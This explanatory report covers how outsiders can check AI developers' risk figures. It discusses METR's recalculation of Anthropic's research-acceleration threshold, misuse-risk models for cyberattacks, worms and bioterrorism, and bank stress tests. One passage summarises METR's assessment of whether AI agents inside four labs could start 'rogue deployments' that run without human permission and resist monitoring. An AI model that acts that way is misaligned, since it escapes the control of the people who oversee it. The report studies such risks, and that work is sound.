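Finally, reviewers judged by the number of problems they find have a reason to list trivial ones and to ignore assumptions that make the estimate too high. Lewis and colleagues found that the useful criticisms of WASH-1400 were hard to pick out from the many poor ones, and that some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" and defended even calculations that were plainly wrong. They also noted that one arbitrary step, which slightly raised the estimated risk, would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

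Planting errors is one way to measure how well a review team finds mistakes. A third party puts ten mistakes, for example, into a copy of the developer's analysis, including some that make the risk look too high, and tells the reviewers that errors were planted but not where. If the team catches six of the ten and also finds nine genuine mistakes, its catch rate is about 60%, so the analysis probably contains about 15 genuine mistakes and the team has missed about six. With only ten planted errors, this estimate is very rough, because the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 80%. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so they should include faulty assumptions about independence as well as arithmetic mistakes.

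The third party can also mark some steps as sound in advance and count how often the reviewers object to them. Reviewers who catch nine planted errors but also object to half of the sound steps are not much use to the decision-maker.

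## Recalculating a figure from the company's own data

A reviewer who tests a developer's assumptions still has to trust that the developer counted correctly. Recalculation checks whether the raw data lead to the published number. Arithmetic errors are the easiest problem to find this way, but often the least important. The choice of data tends to matter more, such as whether a trend line includes models that the company never released. Analysts also make many small decisions, such as where to start the trend, and rarely mention them because each one seems too minor to explain. Together, these decisions can move a result across a threshold, as METR's work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows.

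### The factor of 2

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic's safety policy defines the doubling that serves as its threshold for automated research. One year must bring as much progress as two years would have brought at the baseline rate. The baseline is demanding because Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

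In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. METR had the private version of the report, and Brinsa writes that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. At that pace, a year of work falls 0.03 years, or about eleven days, short of two baseline years, which is a smaller difference than anyone can measure in research progress.

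"Less than 2" accurately described 1.97, but it would also have described 1.2. Rounded to one decimal place, the same calculation gives 2.0, so Anthropic could accurately have reported either "less than 2" or "2.0", which would have left readers with opposite impressions. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" also hid the uncertainty, because it sounds close to certain. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too high as too low, there is about a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance, but probably not enough for a reader to ignore it.

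METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed this threshold and that they posed a low catastrophic risk. These judgments are consistent because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low. "Plausibly" also didn't mean "probably". According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

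### METR's own estimate

During its eleven weeks inside the company, METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks in October 2026 than it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if it has a clear goal and someone can grade the result. Most of the team thought improvement was about twice as fast, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

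The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast these scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
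| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the pace has barely changed or almost tripled, at least on this index.

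Task difficulty matters so much because benchmarks measure ability indirectly. If a benchmark has many tasks of nearly the same difficulty, a small improvement in ability lets a model solve many of them at once, and its score rises sharply. The same rise takes a much larger improvement when the difficulties are spread out. An analyst who assumes the wrong spread will overestimate some gains in ability and underestimate others, which can make steady progress look like acceleration.

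Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this kind of distortion in another of METR's measures. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

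METR gave two possible explanations for the result of 1.4 for all developers and did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 is probably too low for Anthropic.

Unreleased models also affected the answer. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). More importantly, these models help distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, jumps by 10 points halfway through the latest year, and then continues at the old pace. A straight line fitted to that year's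 scores would rise by about 30 points a year, so the pace would appear to have doubled. Only scores from models that come well after the jump can show that it hasn't.

METR thought the newer internal models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone, but both could have happened. A LessWrong user redrew METR's published graph with a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a steeper trend (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). That version matched the points quite well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. It is one person's quick reanalysis, but METR's graph would have been much less useful if it had shown only the fitted line.

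The result is a ratio, so the earlier period matters as much as the recent one. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before that. If the earlier pace had been 20 points, the same recent progress would be a speedup of only 1.45. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with its fastest sustained progress, but METR's baseline includes a relatively slow stretch for the company, so 1.9 may be too high for judging the threshold. It could also be too low, since AI may already have been helping somewhat during the baseline period.

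### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus.

If the pace of progress doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. That would miss a threshold defined as a doubling caused by AI alone. But Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% easily qualifies.

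Larger figures were also circulating, but they measured other things. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company had also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues disagree with, worked out what the increase in merged code implied for researchers' total output. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, the gain from coding agents alone was more than 2 times in every model Kwa tried.

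Doubling researchers' output would still fall well short of the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If only labour speeds up, the rate of discovery is multiplied by the square root of that speedup. Doubling labour would therefore multiply the rate of discovery by about 1.4. Overall progress would rise by less, because part of it comes from larger training runs.

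Cotra then works backwards from METR's result. To double overall progress, discoveries would have to come 2 to 3 times as fast, so labour would have to be 4 to 9 times as fast. Labour might now need to be about 10 times as fast, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the staff's figure of 12. But the match is weak support, because the calculation could reasonably have given a much higher or lower number, and METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

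Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion a few days later on different grounds. In a share-sale filing of November 10, quoted by Zinner, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

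An outsider can't check a company's expectations by recalculating past data. They would need the company's forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Past data also lags, because benchmark scores reflect research that finished some time ago. In a November 2 filing, Anthropic admitted that it had identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

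### Assessing four companies from scratch

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* started from two questions rather than from a developer's figure. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026 could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It also asked how well such a group could withstand the companies' security and monitoring.

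The evaluators tested the companies' internal models as well as public ones. They combined the results with published research, confidential information about how each company used and monitored AI, and a red-team exercise inside Anthropic. They sorted the evidence by whether agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would leave them an opportunity. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

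This approach can assess a danger even when no developer has published a number for it. But METR's conclusion contains no probability, and "plausibly" could mean 5% or 50%. A reader can't use the conclusion to check Anthropic's February rating of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", because agents might start a small rogue deployment without causing a catastrophe. A reader also can't tell which of the four companies was most at risk, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them.

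Under the pilot's terms, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so the public might never have heard about a company that disliked its results. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced such decisions.

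### A procedure for recalculating a risk figure

The checker should begin by writing down exactly what the figure measures, including the baseline and the date, because these details are easily lost. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". But METR's baseline ended in October 2025, so the faster trend had already begun a year before that November story.

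Next, the checker should reproduce the developer's number with the developer's own data and method, before changing anything. If the two results differ, someone has made a mistake or the written method is incomplete. A checker who skips this step won't know whether a later difference comes from a better assumption or from a mistake in reading the data.

The checker should then list the decisions that another competent analyst might have made differently, preferably before seeing how any of them affects the result. Otherwise, the checker may include only the alternatives that support the result they want. When the research group Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it prepared each dataset in four ways and fitted eight trends to each version, for a total of 32 analyses per dataset. One of the four versions guards against mistaking a company's more frequent model releases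 for faster progress.

Running all the combinations shows which conclusions are fragile. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not affect the doubling time if it multiplied every horizon by the same amount, but it would if it got larger for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether more skilled people had timed the harder tasks, which could cause that kind of error. The list should include untested decisions such as who timed which tasks.

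Finally, the checker should publish the full spread of results and say which decisions move the result across the threshold. The share of analyses above the threshold isn't a probability. If four out of ten analyses exceed it, adding five slight variations of an analysis that falls below it would cut the share from 40% to 27% without any new evidence. In the worked example, the combinations above the tolerance all assume that the safeguards fail together. That assumption matters more than the number of combinations because a test team can check whether it is true.

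## Building a separate model of misuse risk

A checker who recalculates a developer's figure still relies on the developer's account of how harm happens. The checker can instead build a separate model from public data and expert judgement, and compare its results with the developer's. Outside groups have built such models for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. These models estimate how much harm AI of a given ability would cause, whichever company made it, so comparing their results with one developer's figure takes some extra work.

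### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a general method. They work at SaferAI, the organisation that scored developers' safety frameworks, and they object that those frameworks set limits on what a model can do instead of on the harm it might cause. Their own method treats risk as three things multiplied together: how often someone starts an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. It has six steps:

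1. Choose scenarios. The modellers combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep a manageable number of the combinations.
2. Split each scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each stage of an attack, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
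4. Pick indicators that anyone can measure, such as an AI model's score on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

The fourth and fifth steps save work later because, once experts have estimated the factors for each score, a checker can look up a new AI model's score and get an estimate without consulting them again. SaferAI first tried this with a single factor in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

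For the fifth step, SaferAI uses a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Answering alone first stops the most confident person from swaying the others, and the second round lets people correct misunderstandings. In SaferAI's version, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

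### Monte Carlo simulation

In the last step, multiplying everyone's best guesses doesn't generally give the most likely total. Multiplying all the lowest values, and then all the highest, gives a range that is far too wide, because the factors are unlikely to all be extreme at once. Modellers use Monte Carlo simulation instead. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

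In the worked example, suppose someone thinks that there are 10 to 20 attempts a year, that 2% to 10% get past both safeguards, and that the uplift is between 0.005 and 0.01, with every value in each range equally likely. The average result is 0.00675 events a year, or about 1 in 150. Nine out of ten results fall between 0.0024 and 0.013, and about 65% exceed the tolerance of 0.005. That 65% is the probability of exceeding the tolerance only for someone who holds those beliefs about the inputs.

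The estimate also depends on drawing the three inputs independently. If a high value for one always came with high values for the others, the average would rise to 0.008 and the top of the range would rise from 0.013 to 0.018. Some correlation is likely when the ranges come from experts, because an expert who thinks AI helps attackers a lot will probably give high answers throughout. SaferAI partly solves this by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert.

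### Nine models of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured harm in dollars a year. Their indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for finding. The benchmarks were a poor match for some of the quantities they were used to predict. For instance, Murray and colleagues used Cybench to predict the size of ransom payments, though they acknowledged that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

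They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked on only one scenario, in which organised criminals hold small companies' data to ransom. Even so, each had to make about 50 estimates, because the scenario had ten factors and they had to consider five levels of AI ability. Between the two rounds, the experts discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

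The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same value for every level of AI ability.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransom scenario, which human experts also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI,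 even though the researchers had told them in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, which made increases likely in most of them. The two decreases are also doubtful, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

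The ransom scenario gives an idea of the uncertainty. Without AI, the researchers assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success and causing about $0.8 million of damage per success, or $102 million a year in all. These are the simulated experts' estimates with AI:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
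| Best of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely value for late 2025 is almost the same as the baseline product, but AI may still have made a difference, because the distribution's long upper tail puts its average far above its most likely value. The range in the first row covers a factor of about 200. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right, since a range that wide is little help in judging whether a particular AI model is acceptable.

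### GovAI's study of computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) examine worms that destroy or lock up data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

Their model is much simpler than SaferAI's. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the leading states. For each class they estimate the probability that it could launch such a worm within a year, and the probability that at least one member would be willing to. Multiplying these gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then:

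P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying the chance of an attack by the damage it would cause gives the expected damage. If the chance is 20% a year and an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion a year. The model covers only the first attack, because that attack might lead to better defences or inspire imitators, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

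Halstead and Righetti then asked how the risk would change if a study found that an AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the most powerful kind of attack code within three months. They assumed that anyone could download this AI and run it without safeguards.

They put these questions to 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts in the summer of 2025, and some of the questions again to 13 superforecasters and 4 experts the following winter. They gave respondents a 16-page summary of the research but left out their own estimates to avoid influencing the answers. They asked respondents to estimate capability and willingness, but set the damage per attack themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion. On this model, the new capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first attack, though this result depends heavily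 on the damage range they chose.

The survey also asked for the overall risk directly, without the model. These are the median answers for 2026:

| Question | Group | Baseline | With the new AI capability | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| | Superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
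| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

The experts' answers to the survey's different questions imply similar increases in risk but different levels of risk. From their baseline answer to the first question, Halstead and Righetti calculated an expected damage of about $2.4 billion a year from the first major attack. Asked for the total from all attacks, the same experts gave a figure six times as high. Halstead and Righetti found the higher figure implausible, because a few huge attacks should account for most of the damage. A checker could therefore have some confidence that this capability would multiply the risk by three or four, but much less confidence in any estimate of the level of risk, which is needed to compare the risk with a tolerance.

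The groups also reached similar totals for different reasons. They disagreed about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable the middle tier of criminal groups was. The respondents expected safeguards to work mostly against less skilled attackers, so safeguards will reduce the risk less if states cause most of it.

The survey's forecasts of when AI would reach the threshold soon looked too late. The median expert expected it in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced working attack code 181 times on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely available version of Mythos without safeguards would meet their threshold. The damage estimates could still be right, since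 they depend on what happens once the capability exists, not on when it arrives. But people who were surprised by how soon it came may also be wrong about how attackers would use it.

### A model of biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a similar model of epidemics started deliberately by lone attackers or very small groups. It has six factors: the number of people with a given level of scientific training, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

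Righetti estimated that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI crossed two capability thresholds and nobody took further precautions. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the probability is 0.02% to 1.4% before the thresholds are crossed and 0.15% to 13% after. The increase is less uncertain than these overlapping ranges suggest, because some of the uncertainty affects both probabilities equally. For example, Righetti put the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at 10% to 40% in both cases.

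Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% before and 0.6% after. These medians are close to his answer, but they are weaker evidence than estimates made without seeing his work.

AI would cross one of the two thresholds if, in a randomised trial, it raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. Researchers can run such a trial and put the result into the model, which is a big advantage over a threshold like "meaningful help".

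### What a trial with novices can change

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without their safety filters, which suits a risk model that counts safeguards as a separate factor.

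Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people succeeded, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

Other results were more favourable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further through the procedures. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

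For Righetti's threshold, the difference in percentage points matters more than the ratio. A rough 95% interval for the difference in core-task completion rates runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 7. An increase of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for these models and participants, though graduates with more time might have done better.

The trial would help less in the worked example. Suppose the attackers there have a 1% chance of success without AI. The developer's uplift of 0.005 then means that AI makes success 1.5 times as likely, and the reviewer's 0.01 means twice as likely. Both are inside the pooled range, so a trial like this one couldn't show which is right. But the uplift's switching value of 0.025 would mean that AI makes success 3.5 times as likely, which is outside the range. If the trial's result applied to these attackers, it would be good evidence that uplift alone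 wouldn't raise the developer's estimate above the tolerance.

This evidence goes out of date quickly. Some of the participants' trouble came from the AI models, which often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Better models may not make those mistakes, and people are also getting better at using AI. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended, and the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos took less time than that. A modeller assessing a later model could use the trial as a starting point, but would need a wider range with a higher upper end.

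### Objections to these models

A benchmark stops being a useful indicator once AI can do all of its tasks. SaferAI's mapping would give the same estimate for an AI that barely managed the hardest task and for one that did it easily. The researchers deliberately chose benchmarks that AI was still far from completing. Experts can estimate the effect of a score that no AI has yet reached, which the researchers argue is an advantage over trials. But each replacement benchmark needs a new round of expert estimates, and experts may struggle to keep up with how fast AI is improving.

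There are also few attacks to check the models against. Ransom attacks are the easiest to check because they happen constantly. Murray and colleagues scaled up their no-AI estimate to the whole criminal industry and got about $600 million a year in ransom payments, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis reported for 2024. But victims often keep attacks quiet, and one source puts the average payment at about $0.55 million while another puts it at $3.9 million. Biology is harder still, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns that uncertain data and the role of hands-on skill make it difficult to set a credible baseline or measure uplift.

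Another weakness is that the models mostly leave out how attackers and defenders would react to changes. If attacks became more profitable, more criminals would try them, and companies that lost a lot of money would spend more on defence, but SaferAI's models hold defences constant. Someone who estimates total damage directly can try to allow for these reactions, so it is worth asking experts for the total as well as the factors, as GovAI did. If experts accept every factor but reject the product, they disagree with the model's structure.

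The choice of scenarios also limits which risks a model covers. Halstead and Righetti left out worms that rewrite themselves after release, although *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) concerns worms that adapt. Adding up a few narrow scenarios therefore tends to understate the total risk, even if every estimate is sound.

Finally, an outside model may be less independent than it looks. GovAI ran its second survey partly so that respondents could take account of an Anthropic report on misuse, and the evidence about Mythos also came from Anthropic. SaferAI used an Anthropic model to simulate experts, which would be a problem for anyone using the results to check Anthropic. The outside groups also overlap. Righetti wrote the bioterrorism report, co-wrote the worm study and was a senior author of the novice trial. This doesn't suggest that the work is biased, but agreement between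 these studies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected studies.

The modellers concede much of this, but their main reply is that people who rely on intuition make the same assumptions without writing them down. Murray and colleagues argue that an explicit model lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". The worm study supports this, because it traced the disagreement to particular classes of attacker. Halstead and Righetti add that even a rough order of magnitude can guide decisions. A rough estimate is useful when it is far from the tolerance, but it doesn't help much when the uncertainty extends well to both sides of it.

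### What the developer would have to disclose

The most important figure for a developer to disclose is its risk estimate before safeguards. Outsiders rarely know how well a company's safeguards work, so SaferAI and GovAI both start by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI. SaferAI justifies this by arguing that determined people can still get around most safeguards, and it suggests adding a factor for access as safeguards improve.

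In the worked example, removing the safeguards raises the developer's estimate from 0.001 to 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 events a year. An outside model that left out the safeguards but otherwise used the developer's numbers would therefore give a figure 50 times the published one. The reviewer's estimate without safeguards is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, four times the developer's, because the two disagree about attackers and uplift. The remaining factor of five between their full estimates comes from disagreement about the safeguards.

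The two sides also need to count the same attackers. An outside risk model usually covers everyone who might attempt an attack, while the developer counts attempts to misuse its own AI model. The developer would have to disclose what share of attackers it expects to use its model, and whether it assumes those it blocks will give up or switch to a competitor's. It should also state whether its baseline is a world without AI or one where other companies' models are already available.

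The numbers also have to be of the same type. SaferAI estimates average damage in dollars, Righetti estimates the probability of an epidemic, and the developer in the worked example estimates the number of successful attacks. To convert between them, an outsider would need the developer's definition of a catastrophic attack and its estimate of the harm from one. The developer should also disclose the range for each input and whether the central figure is an average or the most likely value, since the two can differ greatly.

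For the indicators, an outsider would need the developer's benchmark scores and trial results for the exact AI model, with the safeguards switched off. A developer that considers these too sensitive to publish could enter them into the outsider's risk model itself, then release the result and a list of the inputs it changed. Righetti has already put his risk model online so that anyone can try their own assumptions.

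## Running one supervisor's model on every firm: bank stress tests and capital floors

Anyone modeling misuse from outside still depends on the developer for most of the data needed to compare their two figures. Bank supervisors have largely solved that problem. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, makes large banks submit detailed data in a standard form, runs its own models on every bank's data, and uses the results to set how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Holding more of it costs the bank money, so banks have the same reason as AI developers to report low risk.

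### Why a lower estimate saves a bank money

Supervisors set a bank's minimum capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. The bank multiplies each loan by a weight, so a $100 loan with a weight of 50% counts as $50. Under Basel I, a 1988 international agreement, every loan in a broad category had the same fixed weight. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, describe how its successor, Basel II, let banks calculate the weights from their own estimates of how likely a borrower was to default, how much the borrower would owe at that point, and what share of that the bank would lose.

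Suppose the capital requirement is 8%. A bank with $100 million of loans at a risk weight of 100% needs $8 million of capital. If its own model lowers the weight to 50%, it needs only $4 million, and can lend against the other $4 million or pay it out to shareholders. Supervisors have to approve the model, but they can't easily re-estimate every borrower's chance of default.

### Evidence that banks understate risk

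German banks moved to the model-based approach in stages, so researchers could compare loans under it with loans still under the traditional rules. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) made this comparison with data on individual loans in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain underreported it more. An earlier draft, *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks' estimates, so a borrower with an estimated 1% chance of default would really have had a 1.5% to 2% chance.

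The new approach reached Germany in 2007, just before a financial crisis that made many forecasts of default look too low. But *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which also used German loan data, found no such error for loans that went through the same crisis under the traditional rules, where a lower estimate saved no capital. The earlier draft also reports that banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based approach, while giving them lower risk weights. Bad luck wouldn't explain the higher rates, and the people setting them seem to have known about risk that the capital calculation left out. The comparison is imperfect because banks presumably had some say in which loans moved to the new approach first.

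A checker doesn't have to wait for defaults to find this kind of bias. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to the same borrower, and each estimates the risk separately. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern held after they allowed for some banks being generally more optimistic than others, so a bank's estimates tended to fall when its own capital was short. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. In the 2014 version, they found that banks' estimates of default probability could differ by as much as 1 percentage point across a whole portfolio.

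Much of the disagreement between banks has causes other than bias, however. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013), Firestone and Rezende examined loans that at least two of nine large US banks had rated. The banks' default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that lenders disagreed more about larger loans, and that loans on which their credit models disagreed carried higher interest rates even after allowing for the known risk. A supervisor who treated every low estimate as an attempt to save capital would therefore often be wrong.

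### How the Federal Reserve's stress test works

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, Congress required the Fed to test every year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession. The test has five steps:

1. The Fed publishes a scenario, an imagined recession with paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. Every bank faces the same one.
2. Banks send the Fed data on their loans, investments and income, mostly through regular regulatory returns.
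3. The Fed runs its own models on the scenario and the data to project each bank's losses, revenue and capital over nine quarters.
4. It finds the lowest point that the bank's capital ratio reaches. This ratio is common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, divided by risk-weighted assets.
5. It uses that low point to calculate the "stress capital buffer" that the bank must hold on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5%.

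The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the formula:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

All three terms are percentages of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be less than 2.5%. If a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 4%, and it must hold at least 8.5% in total. The very largest banks must also add a surcharge.

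In the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose a combined total of nearly $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the minimum. Loans accounted for $625 billion of the losses, and credit cards alone for almost a third of the total, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. The Fed also publishes results for each bank. In American Express's result, the ratio fell from 10.5% to 9.7%, so the formula would have given it a buffer above 2.5% only if it had planned dividends of more than 1.7% of its risk-weighted assets, about $4.4 billion.

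The fall of 1.6 percentage points was smaller than in recent years, but that doesn't show that banks had become safer, because the Fed had also changed the scenario:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in GDP | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |

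The 2026 scenario was milder in some ways and harsher in others, and the test covered 32 banks instead of 22. Using the same scenario for every bank lets the supervisor compare banks within a year, but to compare one year with the next, it would also have to run the old scenario on the new data.

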